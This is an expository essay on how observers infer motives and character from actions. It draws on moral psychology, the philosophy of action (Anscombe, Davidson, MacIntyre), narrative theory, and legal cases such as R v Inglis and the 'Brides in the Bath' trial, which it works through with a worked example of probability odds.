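# How the same action can be explained by different motives, and when motives amount to character

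## What a motive is and why one action can fit several

A motive is what someone wants to achieve by acting, or the pattern (revenge, ambition, pity) that links that goal to the act. Nobody can observe a motive directly. Other people try to infer it from the act, and often find that several motives fit. Psychologists, philosophers and criminal lawyers have all worked on this problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "motive".

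Moral psychologists use a simple case with two friends. Ace has behaved cruelly, and Zara tells him so. What she says is true, and it hurts him. She may have said it to help him become a better person or to wound him. Each of these rival motives fits everything an onlooker saw and heard.

The psychologists separate five things that people may be judging in such a case.

| Target of judgement | The observer's question | Zara and Ace |
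|---|---|---|
| Action | What did she do? | She told Ace that he had been cruel |
| Outcome | What came of it? | Ace was hurt |
| Intention | Did she mean to do it? | She planned to tell him the truth |
| Motive | What did she want? | To improve him, or to hurt him |
| Character | What kind of person is she? | A good friend, or a spiteful one |

An onlooker can see the action and the outcome but has to infer the rest, and intention and motive are the easiest pair to confuse. An intention is a plan for a particular act, and it comes from a motive together with a belief. For example, Zara wants Ace to improve and believes that the truth will improve him, so she plans to tell him the truth. If she came to believe that a week of silence would do him more good, the same motive would lead her to say nothing. We learn little about her motive from knowing that she spoke deliberately, because she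 would have done so whether she was being kind or spiteful.

Character is broader than a motive because it covers the recurring patterns in what a person wants and does. A single remark by Zara may have more to do with the situation than with any such pattern. Perhaps Ace had just insulted her. Observers also reason from character to motive. Someone who already thinks Zara is spiteful will suspect that she wanted to hurt Ace before giving the remark much thought.

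Zara's motive would still be unclear if she had lied and told Ace that he had done nothing wrong. She might have wanted to spare his feelings, or wanted him to carry on as before until he had no friends left.

### Many motives for one action, many actions for one motive

The same action can come from many different motives, which psychologists call *motive multiplicity*. If Ace helps Zara move to a new flat, he may feel sorry for her, want her approval, or think it fair because she once helped him. Some actions are less ambiguous than others. Most people would guess that a bank robber wants money, and they would usually be right.

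When an action fits several motives, observers rely on a prior, meaning how likely they thought each motive was before they saw the action. Priors can be badly wrong. For example, people who learn that blood donors were paid underestimate how many would have donated without payment. Priors also vary from person to person, so someone who thinks altruism is rare needs less evidence to conclude that a helper acted out of self-interest. Two neighbours could watch Ace carry boxes all afternoon, agree about every detail, and still disagree about why he did it.

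Conversely, one motive can lead to many different actions, which is called *action multiplicity*. If Ace wants to cheer Zara up, he can take her on a hike or out to dinner, and an observer who knows what he wants still cannot predict which he will choose. Motive multiplicity creates the opposite problem, making it hard to infer a motive from an action.

Rival motives can sometimes be told apart, because some actions serve one motive much better than another. A person who gives to charity for the sake of her reputation does better to give in public. If she gives just as much when nobody will find out, reputation becomes a poor explanation. A *discriminating test* is a change of circumstances in which rival motives would lead to different actions. If Ace apologised and mended his ways, that would test Zara's motive. She would still have a reason to raise the matter again if she enjoyed hurting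 him, but not if she wanted to help him.

One weakness of such tests is that people know others are watching. Some turn down payment for a good deed to show that they did not do it for money. Someone with a selfish motive can do the same if she values the reputation more than the payment.

### A feeling or an aim: the Inglis case

Criminal lawyers use "motive" in two ways. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) illustrates them with a woman who kills her son out of compassion and a burglar who enters a building to steal. The woman's motive is a feeling that drives her to act, while the burglar's is an aim beyond the act of entering. Legal writers who think of motives as feelings tend to treat them as separate from intentions and as causes of them. Those who think of motives as aims treat a motive as a further intention that the act serves.

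The woman in the example is Frances Inglis, and the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Inglis* (2010) gives the facts. In July 2007 her son Thomas, aged 21, fell out of a moving ambulance and suffered catastrophic head injuries. A consultant told the family that he might one day live independently, but Inglis did not believe it. That September she injected him with heroin in his hospital bed. His heart stopped and the staff revived him, but his condition was much worse afterwards. The police charged her with attempted murder, and her bail conditions barred her from seeing him. In November 2008 she got in to see him anyway, injected a fatal dose, and glued and barricaded the door so that nobody could revive him again.

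A jury convicted her of murder and attempted murder. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions, stating that "mercy killing is murder". She intended to kill, and no motive, however loving, could be a defence. Her motive did affect her sentence. English law lists a killer's belief that the murder was an act of mercy as a mitigating factor. The judges also held that planning, a disabled victim and a position of trust, which normally make a murder worse, should not count against someone who genuinely believes that she is acting out of mercy, since almost every mercy killing involves all three. They cut her minimum term from nine years to five, also taking into account her depression and the strain she had been under.

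The judges named two motives. She was convinced that she had to release Thomas from a living hell, and she was herself unable to cope with what had happened to him. Much of the evidence fits both. After his death her mental state improved and she spoke of a burden lifted, as one would expect either of a mother who thought her son was at last at peace or of a mother who could not bear to go on. The two injections leave no doubt about her intention, but they also fit both motives.

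One fact does suggest mercy. She knew that the hospital might eventually withdraw food and water, which would have ended Thomas's life without her committing a crime. She rejected this as barbaric because she expected him to die slowly and in distress. This is not decisive, since waiting would also have prolonged her own ordeal. The two motives would have been easier to tell apart if she had believed that Thomas was severely disabled but free of pain, but she never did. The court had no doubt that her belief in mercy was genuine, and it ruled out neither motive. A person can act from two rival motives at once, and Güver cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick for the view that mixed motives are the norm.

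### Güver's proposal and the case against it

Güver thinks there is no deep difference between a motive described as a feeling and one described as an aim. He argues that in both cases the motive is the agent's *focal desire*, the outermost desire that is guiding her and whose satisfaction would complete what she is doing. Someone who kills from compassion does so because she wants to end another person's suffering, and someone who enters a building with the aim of stealing does so because she wants the property.

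The word "outermost" matters most here. In Güver's example, a woman is queuing for ice cream. Getting out her wallet is only a means, so it is not her motive. On a popular rival view, her motive is her *ultimate* desire, what she wants for its own sake. Güver objects that hardly anyone wants ice cream for its own sake (she may want to cool down), so the rival view absurdly implies that she is not queuing in order to eat ice cream. Happiness is not her motive either, because the thought of a happy life does almost nothing to guide her through the queue. Motives can also change partway through an action. If she reaches into her bag and cannot find the wallet, she is soon rummaging in order to find it, and ice cream is no longer part of her motive.

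Güver concedes that how to distinguish focal desires from others is contentious. For conscious motives, he picks the furthest desire on which the agent took herself to be acting. For unconscious ones, he picks the desire she would name if she reflected fully. Frances Inglis named her son's suffering as her motive. If her inability to cope was also at work without her knowing it, the account depends on what she would have said after full reflection, and a court cannot question a hypothetical version of her. That may not be an objection to it as an account of what motives are, but it gives an observer little help in finding them.

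A deeper disagreement is over whether motives are causes. Güver holds that a motive both causes and explains an action, while Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, denied that it is a cause. She also held that motive is a wider notion than intention, because some motives do not point to a future goal. Revenge, for example, is a response to a past event, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother". Others, such as friendship, are ways of interpreting the whole action, and she called these "motive-in-general". Güver can answer that the avenger also has a desire to avenge his brother, which the killing satisfies. But this may only rename revenge rather than explain it, since the reason for the killing still lies in the brother's death. Defining a motive as an end *or* a pattern that links the end to the act leaves room for both views.

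### From a single motive to a character

Observers usually know something of an action's *narrative context*, which is the agent's history, circumstances, relationships and later conduct, told as a connected sequence that includes the action. If Zara has supported Ace for years and calls the next morning to see how he is, her remark looks like a friend's. If she wants his job and repeats the story to their manager, the same remark looks like an attack.

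A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if someone dropped it. On what Güver describes as the conventional view, a desire is itself a disposition to behave in ways aimed at satisfying it.

A *character trait*, such as generosity or vanity, is a disposition to be moved by a certain kind of motive, and a person's character is the whole set of these traits. A generous person tends to be moved by other people's needs, so one generous act is not enough to show that someone is generous.

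The last of these terms applies to machines as well as people. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the *intentional stance*, a method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever furthers its goals in the light of those beliefs. One can also predict from a thing's physical make-up or its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour its owner set. With a chess computer, it is often easier to reason that it will not take the knight because it does not want to lose its rook. *Precis of the intentional stance* (Dennett, 1988) counts any system that people can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". That includes designed systems, meaning machines or programs that people have built or trained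 to act.

The method cannot always identify a person's motive, because different motives can lead to the same prediction. Someone who correctly expects Zara to speak up may still be wrong about what she wants.

### Why it matters which motive is the right one

Knowing a person's motive helps predict what she will do when circumstances change. If she helps out of concern for others, she will probably help again when there is nothing in it for her, but if she helps for advantage, she will stop when helping no longer benefits her.

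Motive also matters for blame, although the law gives it less weight than most people would. *Why Motive Matters* (Williams, Votruba and Eagle, 2025) points out that under American criminal law, a thief who takes a wallet to buy life-saving medicine is generally as guilty as one who wants drugs. In exceptions such as bribery and self-defence, the court also has to decide what the person's purpose was, and motive plays a larger role in sentencing. The paper describes an experiment by Alicke (1992) in which a speeding driver causes an accident. Participants blamed him more if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. They also more often named him as the main cause of the crash, even though his reason for speeding had no effect on how it happened. Williams and colleagues caution that the experiment concerned an accident, whereas many criminal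 charges involve no such doubt about intent or cause.

*Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law* (Segev, 2025) sets out an argument that people are not wrong to care this much about motives. It holds that how culpable people are depends ultimately on the reasons that motivate them, and that criminal law ought to track culpability. In many countries, however, criminal liability depends mostly on beliefs and intentions, so if the argument is right, those laws are unjust. Someone could reject the first premise by holding that a killer who knows what she is doing is fully culpable whatever her reasons. There is also a practical reason to limit the role of motive in criminal law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in a passage quoted by the Court of Appeal in *Inglis* that compassion could become a cover for selfish killings, not least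 because people often act from mixed motives.

As for trust, Williams and colleagues suggest that people care about an offender's motive because it helps them estimate how much he values other people's welfare relative to his own, and so how he might treat them later. This evolutionary hypothesis draws on earlier research, and they do not test it, but it fits how people judge good deeds that turn out to have a selfish motive. In one series of experiments, participants thought worse of a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win over a woman who worked there than of a man who did the same at a coffee shop, even though only the first had helped anyone in need. Such suspicion is not universal. When a helper gains in reputation, Americans tend to infer a more selfish motive, but Japanese participants do not infer one from the gain alone.

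## How a story gives a man digging in his garden a motive

A man is digging in his garden, and someone asks what he is doing. Alasdair MacIntyre, the Scottish-born moral philosopher, used this scene in chapter 15 of *After Virtue* (1981) and listed five answers that could all be true: digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter and pleasing his wife.

Some of these answers describe what he means to do. Others may describe only effects, including ones he doesn't know about. If his wife is watching, happy to see him out of his armchair, he is pleasing her even if he hasn't thought of her all morning. So an observer who has all five answers still can't explain the digging without knowing how they fit together and which of them is his reason for digging.

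In MacIntyre's example, the man may chiefly want to get the garden in order before winter, with the exercise and his wife's pleasure as by-products, or he may chiefly want to please his wife by taking exercise. MacIntyre calls this chief aim the man's "primary intention", but it is also his motive, because he digs to achieve it.

An observer needs different background knowledge for each explanation. If the man is preparing for winter, she has to know about the household's gardening year, such as what the couple planted in spring and when the frosts come. If he is exercising to please his wife, she has to know about the marriage. Perhaps his wife has been asking him to move about more ever since a doctor warned him about his heart.

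MacIntyre calls the household and the marriage *settings*, and he thinks every setting has a history. The same hour of digging can be part of both histories. The motive makes no sense without a setting, because a man cannot be preparing his garden for winter if he will have no garden to tend next spring. MacIntyre concludes that we cannot describe behaviour properly without mentioning intentions, or intentions without mentioning settings, and that narrative history is therefore the basic way to describe human action.

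In another of his examples, a young man at a bus stop turns to a stranger and tells him the Latin name of the common wild duck. The sentence is clear, but it isn't clear what he is doing by saying it. He may have mistaken the stranger for someone who asked him about ducks in the library yesterday. He may be shy, and his therapist may have told him to practise talking to strangers. Or he may be a spy giving a password. Any of these stories would make sense of the remark and give him a motive. But all three fit what the stranger heard, and at most one is likely to be true.

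### What he would do if his beliefs changed

MacIntyre does have a way of choosing between stories. Suppose the man says that he gardens for healthy exercise and to please his wife. He may be sincere about both, but we still do not know how much each matters. MacIntyre would ask whether the man would carry on if he found that his gardening no longer pleased his wife, but still thought it healthy. MacIntyre would also ask whether the man would carry on if he stopped thinking it healthy but still believed that it pleased her, or if he gave up both beliefs. An intention is primary if the man would not have acted as he did without it.

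MacIntyre does not work through the possible answers, but the main ones are easy to set out.

| It no longer pleases her but is still healthy | It is not healthy but still pleases her | It is neither | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Carries on | Stops | He does it for his wife |
| Carries on | Stops | Stops | He does it for his health |
| Carries on | Carries on | Stops | Either reason is enough |
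| Stops | Stops | Stops | He needs both reasons |
| Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | He has some other motive, such as the vegetables |

This test helps distinguish between motives, like asking whether Zara would keep criticising Ace after he had mended his ways. Computer scientists have since built a formal test of intention on a similar question. In ordinary life we can seldom test every case in the table, and have to wait for circumstances to change one of the man's beliefs.

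Even then, the change has to leave everything else the same. Suppose his wife tells him that she no longer likes him gardening because he walks mud through the house. He has now lost one reason to dig and gained a reason to stop. If he stops, that does not show that he had been digging for her sake, because a man who dug only for his health might also stop to avoid an argument.

### The man at the pump

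MacIntyre's list of answers resembles an older example from Anscombe, in which a man is pumping water into the drinking-water tank of a house. Someone else has poisoned the source, hoping to kill the people in the house, who lead a murderous regime, so that better people will take power. The poisoner has explained all this to the man at the pump. Meanwhile, the man's arm muscles are tightening, his arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm.

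Anscombe uses the question "Why?" to pick out the descriptions of an action that matter. An article on intention in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the first two answers. The man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water to replenish the house's supply. If he has joined the plot, he is replenishing the supply to poison the people who live there. Anscombe counts this as one action under four descriptions, from A (moving his arm) to D (poisoning the inhabitants). Each description after the first gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and D gives the intention behind the whole series.

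The shadow on the rockery is not in the series, because if someone asked the man why he was casting it, he could reply that he did not know he was, and the question would no longer apply. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives a more everyday example. He is typing, preparing a handout for a class and, without knowing it, about to make his computer crash. He is doing the first two intentionally but not the third, although all three descriptions are true.

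One can keep asking "Why?" after D. The man may say that he wants good people to come to power, but that may or may not happen later, and it is not part of what he is doing at the pump.

The movement of an arm counts as poisoning a household because of its circumstances, including the poison, the pipes and the people who drink the water. Speaks complains that it is hard to know what Anscombe would count as circumstances. MacIntyre offers at least part of an answer with his settings and their histories. His example, unlike hers, involves two series of actions. Digging, gardening and preparing for winter form one series, like the steps at the pump. The same digging also begins a second series, in which the man takes exercise to please his wife. If both series are open to him, the question "Why?" will have two good answers, and we will still want to know which one moved him.

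In another version of the pump case, the man knows about the poison but has no interest in the plot. He says he only wanted his pay and was doing his usual job. Anscombe holds that, if this is true, he intentionally replenished the water supply but did not intentionally poison anyone. This claim about his intention does not excuse him.

Anscombe argues that a man can't choose his intentions just by choosing what to say about them, because an observer can check his story up to a point. For the story to be believable, pumping must really be his usual job, and he must not go out of his way to help the poisoning. If he calls someone away from the source just as she is about to notice something odd, he needs a believable reason. He might have one, but if such incidents keep happening, his story becomes hard to accept.

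These checks cannot settle every case. A man who does not care whether the people die and a man who is privately delighted may act and look exactly the same. MacIntyre's question would not distinguish them either, because both want their pay and would keep pumping if they learned that the water was clean. Perhaps that is the right result, since the second man's delight may play no part in making him pump. The case would be different if he had taken the job hoping for something like this.

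The gardener may also be wrong about why he gardens. Anscombe thought that when people act intentionally, they can normally say what they are doing and why without observing themselves, just as they know where their legs are without looking. Speaks argues that self-deception is a counterexample, and he sees no way around it. A man who tells himself that he is only earning his wages, when in fact he wants certain people dead, acts intentionally but gives the wrong reason.

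### Motives that look back, look forward or interpret

In the pump example, each step is a means to a further end. Many motives do not explain an action this way, and Anscombe distinguished three kinds, any of which could explain why the gardener is digging.

A *forward-looking* motive is an end that the action is supposed to bring about, such as beans in June. She equates this with an intention. Revenge, gratitude, remorse and pity are *backward-looking* motives. The man may be digging out of gratitude because his wife nursed him through pneumonia last winter. As Speaks summarises it, the past event is relevant only because the agent sees it as good or bad. A bang that makes someone jump also comes before the movement it explains, but he doesn't have to think the bang good or bad to jump.

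Love, like friendship, is an *interpretative* motive, or motive-in-general. Someone who says that the man is digging out of love asks us to see the whole morning's work in a certain light. Speaks objects that Anscombe largely leaves open what "interpreting" an action involves. MacIntyre would presumably answer that it involves telling the story of the marriage.

His question about changed beliefs works best with forward-looking motives and fairly well with backward-looking ones. We can ask, for example, what the man would do if he found out that a hired nurse had sat up with him all those nights while his wife was away. The question works badly with love, because acting out of love doesn't depend on any single belief. If the man learns that his wife dislikes the digging, he may stop at once and cook her dinner, because he still loves her. To tell love from a desire to win one particular smile,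 we would have to see what he does next, and probably for the rest of the year.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised a difficulty for all such stories in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the gardener wants to please his wife and to get some exercise, and believes that digging will achieve both. Either reason would make sense of the digging, but this morning he may have gone out only for the exercise. In that case, the story about the marriage is right about his wishes, his beliefs and what he did, and wrong only that he dug *because* he wanted to please her.

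Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. He defined a reason as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action together with a belief that the action is of that kind. He agreed that one action can have many descriptions. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He also agreed that giving a reason places an action in a pattern that makes sense of it. But several patterns can make sense of the same action, and he thought only causation could determine which one explains it.

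His conclusion appears to contradict Anscombe's denial that motives are causes. Speaks thinks part of the disagreement may be only apparent. Anscombe uses "mental causes" to mean things that pass through a person's awareness, such as a sudden image or a knock at the door. A desire for apples can lead someone to fetch one without becoming a conscious event. Such a desire is a reason but not a mental cause, though it could still be a cause of some other sort.

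MacIntyre is closer to Davidson than his emphasis on stories might suggest. He writes that we need to know which of the gardener's beliefs are causally effective, and he proposes to find out by asking whether the man would still dig if his beliefs changed. This works in simple cases. If the man stops digging as soon as he learns that it does nothing for his health, although he knows it still pleases his wife, then pleasing her was not enough to keep him digging.

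The test fails when the man has a second reason that he isn't acting on but would act on if he lost the first. Suppose he is digging today purely for his wife. He also knows that digging is good for his heart, but that isn't why he is doing it. If he learned that she no longer cared, he would think of his heart for the first time that day and carry on. The test would then suggest, correctly, that he had never needed his wife as a reason, but we could easily conclude from this, wrongly, that he was not digging for her. The third row of the table therefore includes both men who are acting on two reasons and men who are acting on one but have another in reserve.

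We can sometimes do better by asking *how* he digs. A man digging for his wife will start with the bed she can see from the window and plant the dahlias she likes, while a man digging for his heart will keep a steady pace and not much care which bed he turns over. A reason he has but is not acting on does not affect these details. This fits Güver's view that a person's motive is the desire that guides her while she acts. It is still not a complete answer to Davidson, because a bed may suit both purposes equally well, and then we cannot tell from the digging which reason he is acting on.

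Davidson later pointed out that his own account also has a gap. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man to fall, yet he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. A reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify what that way is.

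The stories so far have belonged to observers. A neighbour's theory about the marriage doesn't make the man dig, but a story he tells himself might. Hinchman's *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* begins with a toddler who piles pillows on a sofa and announces that he is building a fort to keep safe from the animals. His story sounds like a commentary on what he is doing, so it is not obvious how it could be part of what makes him do it. Hinchman argues that forming an intention is like telling a story to one's later self, in which the person who has to do the work is a character. When the gardener resolves in September to dig every Saturday, he expects to look back in spring and see the point of it. On a wet Saturday in November, he may not want to dig, but he keeps going because he is still caught up in that story.

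If this is right, some stories are among the causes of what people do, which brings MacIntyre's view closer to Davidson's. But Hinchman is writing about how people keep to their intentions when tempted. A man who wanders out on a fine morning and picks up a spade may have no such story in mind, but he still has a reason for digging.

### Learning to explain by reasons

In *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Hutto gives stories a different role, which is to teach children to explain what people do by what they believe and want. His *narrative practice hypothesis* is that children normally learn this from stories about people who act for reasons, with adults helping them follow what is going on. Many psychologists think instead that children develop something like a theory of other minds, perhaps with the help of an inborn mechanism. Others think that children imagine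 themselves in another person's place.

*Little Red Riding Hood* is one of his examples. The girl wants to visit her grandmother and believes that the figure in the bed is her grandmother, so she goes up to the bed. A child who hears this story and talks it over with a parent is learning how a belief and a desire combine to produce an action. The child also learns what else can matter, such as what the girl's mother told her before she set out, and what wolves are like. That would explain why people so readily ask about a man's wife, his doctor and last year's frost when they want to know why he is digging.

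The main objection is that the hypothesis is circular. To follow the story, a child must already understand that Red Riding Hood has a false belief about who is in the bed, and this seems to be the very ability that the story was supposed to teach. Critics can also point to studies of infants too young for stories. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, reported that infants looked longer when an adult reached for a toy in a place where she had no reason to think it was. Later attempts to find such early understanding have had mixed results.

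Hutto replies that young children may understand desires and beliefs without knowing how to combine them to explain an action. A toddler can see that someone wants a biscuit, and may have some sense of what another person thinks. To explain an action by a reason, the child also has to see how a particular belief and desire led to it in the circumstances. This reply makes Hutto's hypothesis more plausible but also more modest, since stories now build on an understanding that came from somewhere else. It would help to study children who had plenty of conversation but heard few stories, though they would be hard to find because so much ordinary conversation consists of telling people what somebody did and why.

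Even if Hutto is right about how people learn to explain actions by reasons, that doesn't settle Davidson's problem of which explanation is true. Hutto thinks that guessing at a stranger's reasons from a distance is unreliable and that it is usually better to ask. The gardener's neighbours would do well to ask him, but he may not know the answer.

### Stories that satisfy without explaining

A different worry about stories is that people may believe them for the wrong reasons. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, starts from an anecdote in Aristotle. A man murdered Mitys of Argos, and later a statue of Mitys fell on the murderer and killed him. This makes a good story even if the murder had nothing to do with the statue's fall. By contrast, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and many centuries later Copernicus proposed it again. These events are also causally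 unconnected, at least as the philosopher Noël Carroll tells it, but they hardly make a story.

Velleman thinks the difference lies in what the audience feels. The murder makes us indignant, and the falling statue satisfies our indignation. He argues that a series of events becomes a story when it arouses feelings and then resolves them. Fear and hope suit beginnings because they are unstable and push towards some outcome, while grief and relief suit endings because they leave little to wait for. He does not deny that most stories also contain causes, but he claims that causes are not what makes them stories or what gives an audience its special sense of having understood.

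The danger is that the audience "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". People know how they feel about the events and take this for knowledge of why they happened. They then make a second mistake by believing the account because it satisfies them emotionally. A good causal explanation is some evidence of truth, so it is generally reasonable to prefer the account that best explains how something came about, but emotional satisfaction alone is no reason to believe an account. Velleman applies this to lawyers, whose stories may persuade a jury for no good reason. Psychologists have found that jurors do make sense of evidence by arranging it into stories.

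The gardener's neighbours could easily make this mistake. Suppose they know that his wife has been ill and that she used to love the flower bed he is digging. "He is doing it for her" gives the story of her illness a comforting ending, while "he wants to lose some weight" does not, so they may find the first explanation more convincing even though both fit everything they have seen.

Velleman also discusses a story in which the motive is a puzzle. The Persian king Cambyses defeated Psammenitus, the king of Egypt, and made him stand by the road while the prisoners passed. Psammenitus stayed silent as his daughter went by dressed as a servant and his son went by on the way to execution. Then he saw an old man he knew among the prisoners and beat his head in grief. The critic Walter Benjamin collected several explanations. Montaigne thought Psammenitus was already so full of grief that the smallest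 addition made it overflow. Or perhaps royal suffering did not move him because it was his own fate. Or perhaps he had been holding his grief in, and the sight of the old man let him relax. Each explanation makes a different story with a different feeling at the end, and Velleman thinks the tale is so stimulating because it leaves the audience to choose among them.

Herodotus, who recorded the incident, reports that Cambyses sent someone to ask Psammenitus for an explanation, although Benjamin claimed that Herodotus offered none. Psammenitus answered that his own family's troubles were too great for tears, but that his friend, who had lost everything on the threshold of old age, deserved them. His answer may not be the whole truth, but none of the later guesses were based on evidence of this kind.

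In *Narrative Understanding*, Prescott-Couch (2024) defends stories but agrees with Velleman that they are a poor way of conveying information about causes. He also rejects the common reply that they convey some special kind of information, such as the "meaning" of events. He thinks they help people understand the social world by training their intellectual skills and making them more alert to what is going on around them.

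One of his examples, *Doing the Best I Can* by the sociologists Kathryn Edin and Timothy Nelson, is about poor fathers in American inner cities who leave their families. The book's life stories suggest that many of these men had high hopes of being good fathers and providers, and left after they could not live up to those hopes. An outsider might instead assume that they did not care about their children. A reader who has followed several of these lives in detail is more likely to think of the first explanation when she meets another such father.

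This is a good defence of reading such books, but it does not remove Velleman's worry, because being alert to more possible motives does not tell anyone which one is correct. The better reply on MacIntyre's behalf is that we can draw predictions from a story about a motive. If the man is digging for his sick wife, he should lose interest in the garden bed when she tells him she would rather he sat with her. Someone who checks this is treating the story as a causal explanation, and it may turn out to be a good one. The mistake Velleman describes is accepting the story because it is touching, without asking what would count against it.

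### Whether a life has the form of a story

MacIntyre wanted to use stories for more than explaining an hour's digging. Mela (2024) explains in *Life's journeys* that MacIntyre introduced narrative into *After Virtue* to solve a problem about how to live. People take part in many activities, each with its own standards and rewards, and the demands of these activities can conflict. A man may have to choose between his garden, his work and his children. MacIntyre feared that such choices would be arbitrary unless the man could see his life as a whole, and he thought that a life has the unity of a story that someone acts out.

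Galen Strawson disagrees. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he rejects both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. Some people, he writes, have little sense that the self they are now was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. He calls them Episodic and counts himself among them. They remember their past but do not feel that it adds up to a story, and he sees no reason to think that they live worse lives. He also suspects that people who keep retelling their lives gradually change the facts, and so come to know themselves less well. If he is right, a gardener with a polished account of his devotion to his wife may know his own motives less well than one who has never thought about it.

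One reply is that explaining an action requires much less than a story of a whole life. An Episodic man can dig a flower bed because he promised his wife he would. We need to know about the promise, but he does not have to experience his marriage as part of a larger story. Strawson anticipated a reply like this. He says that if making a cup of coffee counts as a narrative because it requires planning ahead and doing things in the right order, then the claim that our lives involve narrative is trivial. Perhaps it is, but a trivial story of this kind is often enough to reveal a motive. His objection is stronger against MacIntyre's larger claim about how people should live.

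The philosopher Peter Goldie was more sympathetic to narrative. In *The Mess Inside* (2012), he argued that people think in narratives when they remember, plan and regret, and that this often helps them. But he insisted that a narrative represents events, and that a life does not represent anything. He also warned that people tend to treat real life like fiction. They see purposes behind accidents, want proper endings, and expect real people to behave as consistently as characters in a novel. A neighbour who thinks of the gardener as a devoted husband may not notice that this morning he just wanted to get out of the house.

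MacIntyre had already answered one version of this objection. The philosopher of history Louis Mink had argued that people tell stories but do not live them, because life has no beginnings, middles or ends. MacIntyre replied that people live their stories before anyone tells them. He was right at least that some of the connections exist before anyone tells the story. If the man promised in April to dig the bed before the first frost, the promise is connected to the digging even if nobody mentions it, and an observer who does not know about it will misunderstand what he is doing. Goldie could accept this, since he thought narratives about real people can be true or false. He would deny only that the man's life was a story all along, with a plot that the digging had to fit.

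## What three drowned wives showed about a repeated act

Several explanations may fit a single action equally well. If something similar happens again, some of them become harder to believe. In *R v Smith* (1915), an English jury had to decide whether a woman had drowned in her bath by accident or whether her husband had killed her. Two of his other wives had also drowned in their baths.

The husband, George Joseph Smith, was a thief and swindler who married eight women, often under a false name. *The Brides in the Bath* (Brooke, 2016), by a retired appeal judge, describes how three of these marriages ended.

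Smith married Bessie Mundy in August 1910. Her father had left her £2,500, but her brother and an uncle held it on terms that let her dispose of most of it only by will. Smith got hold of £139 of her spare cash and disappeared within weeks. They met again in March 1912 and moved to Herne Bay, on the Kent coast. Their lodgings had no bathroom, so he bought a bath from an ironmonger. They made wills in each other's favour, and he twice told a doctor that she suffered from fits. On 13 July the doctor found her dead in the bath and certified that she had died of a fit. A coroner's jury returned a verdict of misadventure. A few days later Smith said to a woman at the local house agent's, "Wasn't it a jolly good job I got her to make a will?"

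In November 1913 George Joseph Smith married Alice Burnham within a week of meeting her. He extracted £104 of her money from her father, helped her make a will in his favour and insured her life for £500. In Blackpool he turned down the first lodgings they saw because there was no bath. He also took her to a doctor and described her as frail. She drowned on 12 December, and the insurers paid him £500 in January.

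Smith married Margaret Lofty in December 1914, after she had arranged life insurance. They took lodgings with a bath in Highgate, north London, and visited a doctor that evening about her headaches. The next day she made a will leaving everything to Smith, and later that day she drowned. Her landlady heard splashing and a sigh, and then Smith playing "Nearer, My God, to Thee" on a harmonium.

Alice's brother read about Margaret's death in a newspaper, noticed its resemblance to Alice's and went to the police, who took statements from 130 witnesses in 40 towns. The prosecution tried Smith only for the murder of Bessie Mundy, but on the second morning of the trial it asked the judge to let the jury hear about the other two deaths. It wanted to use them to answer his defence that Bessie had died by accident, not to argue that he was the sort of man who would murder a wife.

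The judge agreed, relying on a rule from *Makin*, an Australian case about infants' bodies buried in a couple's garden. Under that rule, prosecutors could not use other crimes to argue that the accused was the kind of person likely to have committed this one, but they could use them to help show whether an act was "designed or accidental". The jury took 22 minutes to convict Smith. His appeal failed in July 1915, and he was hanged in August.

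### How repetition counts against accident

One drowning in a bath was weak evidence of murder. A doctor and a coroner's jury looked into Bessie Mundy's death at the time and found nothing suspicious. Three drownings are much harder to put down to bad luck, as some simple arithmetic with invented figures shows.

Suppose that, before hearing about any of the deaths, an observer puts the odds that Smith is drowning his wives at 1 to 10,000, and that a wife's drowning is 50 times more likely if he is than if he is innocent. Each death then multiplies the odds by 50. After one death they are 1 to 200, so the observer should still think an accident far more likely. After two they are 1 to 4, and after three they are 12.5 to 1 in favour of murder, a probability of about 93 per cent. Each death is equally strong evidence, but the third makes murder probable because the first two had already raised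 the odds.

The calculation treats the deaths as *independent*, meaning that if Smith is innocent, one wife's drowning makes another's no more likely. But the deaths might share an innocent cause. Perhaps Smith was drawn to women in poor health. The three baths were also all short, narrow and steeply sloped at one end, and perhaps that shape was dangerous. If there could be a shared cause, a second accident is less surprising after the first. Suppose that the second and third deaths therefore multiply the odds by only 5 each.

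| | All three deaths count 50 times | The second and third count 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Before any death | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| After the first | 1 to 200 | 1 to 200 |
| After the second | 1 to 4 | 1 to 40 |
| After the third | 12.5 to 1 | 1 to 8 |

After the same three deaths, the probability of murder is now only about 11 per cent, or odds of 1 to 8. A more sceptical prior can have the same effect. If the observer had started at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and multiplied them by 50 for each death, she would also have ended at 1 to 8.

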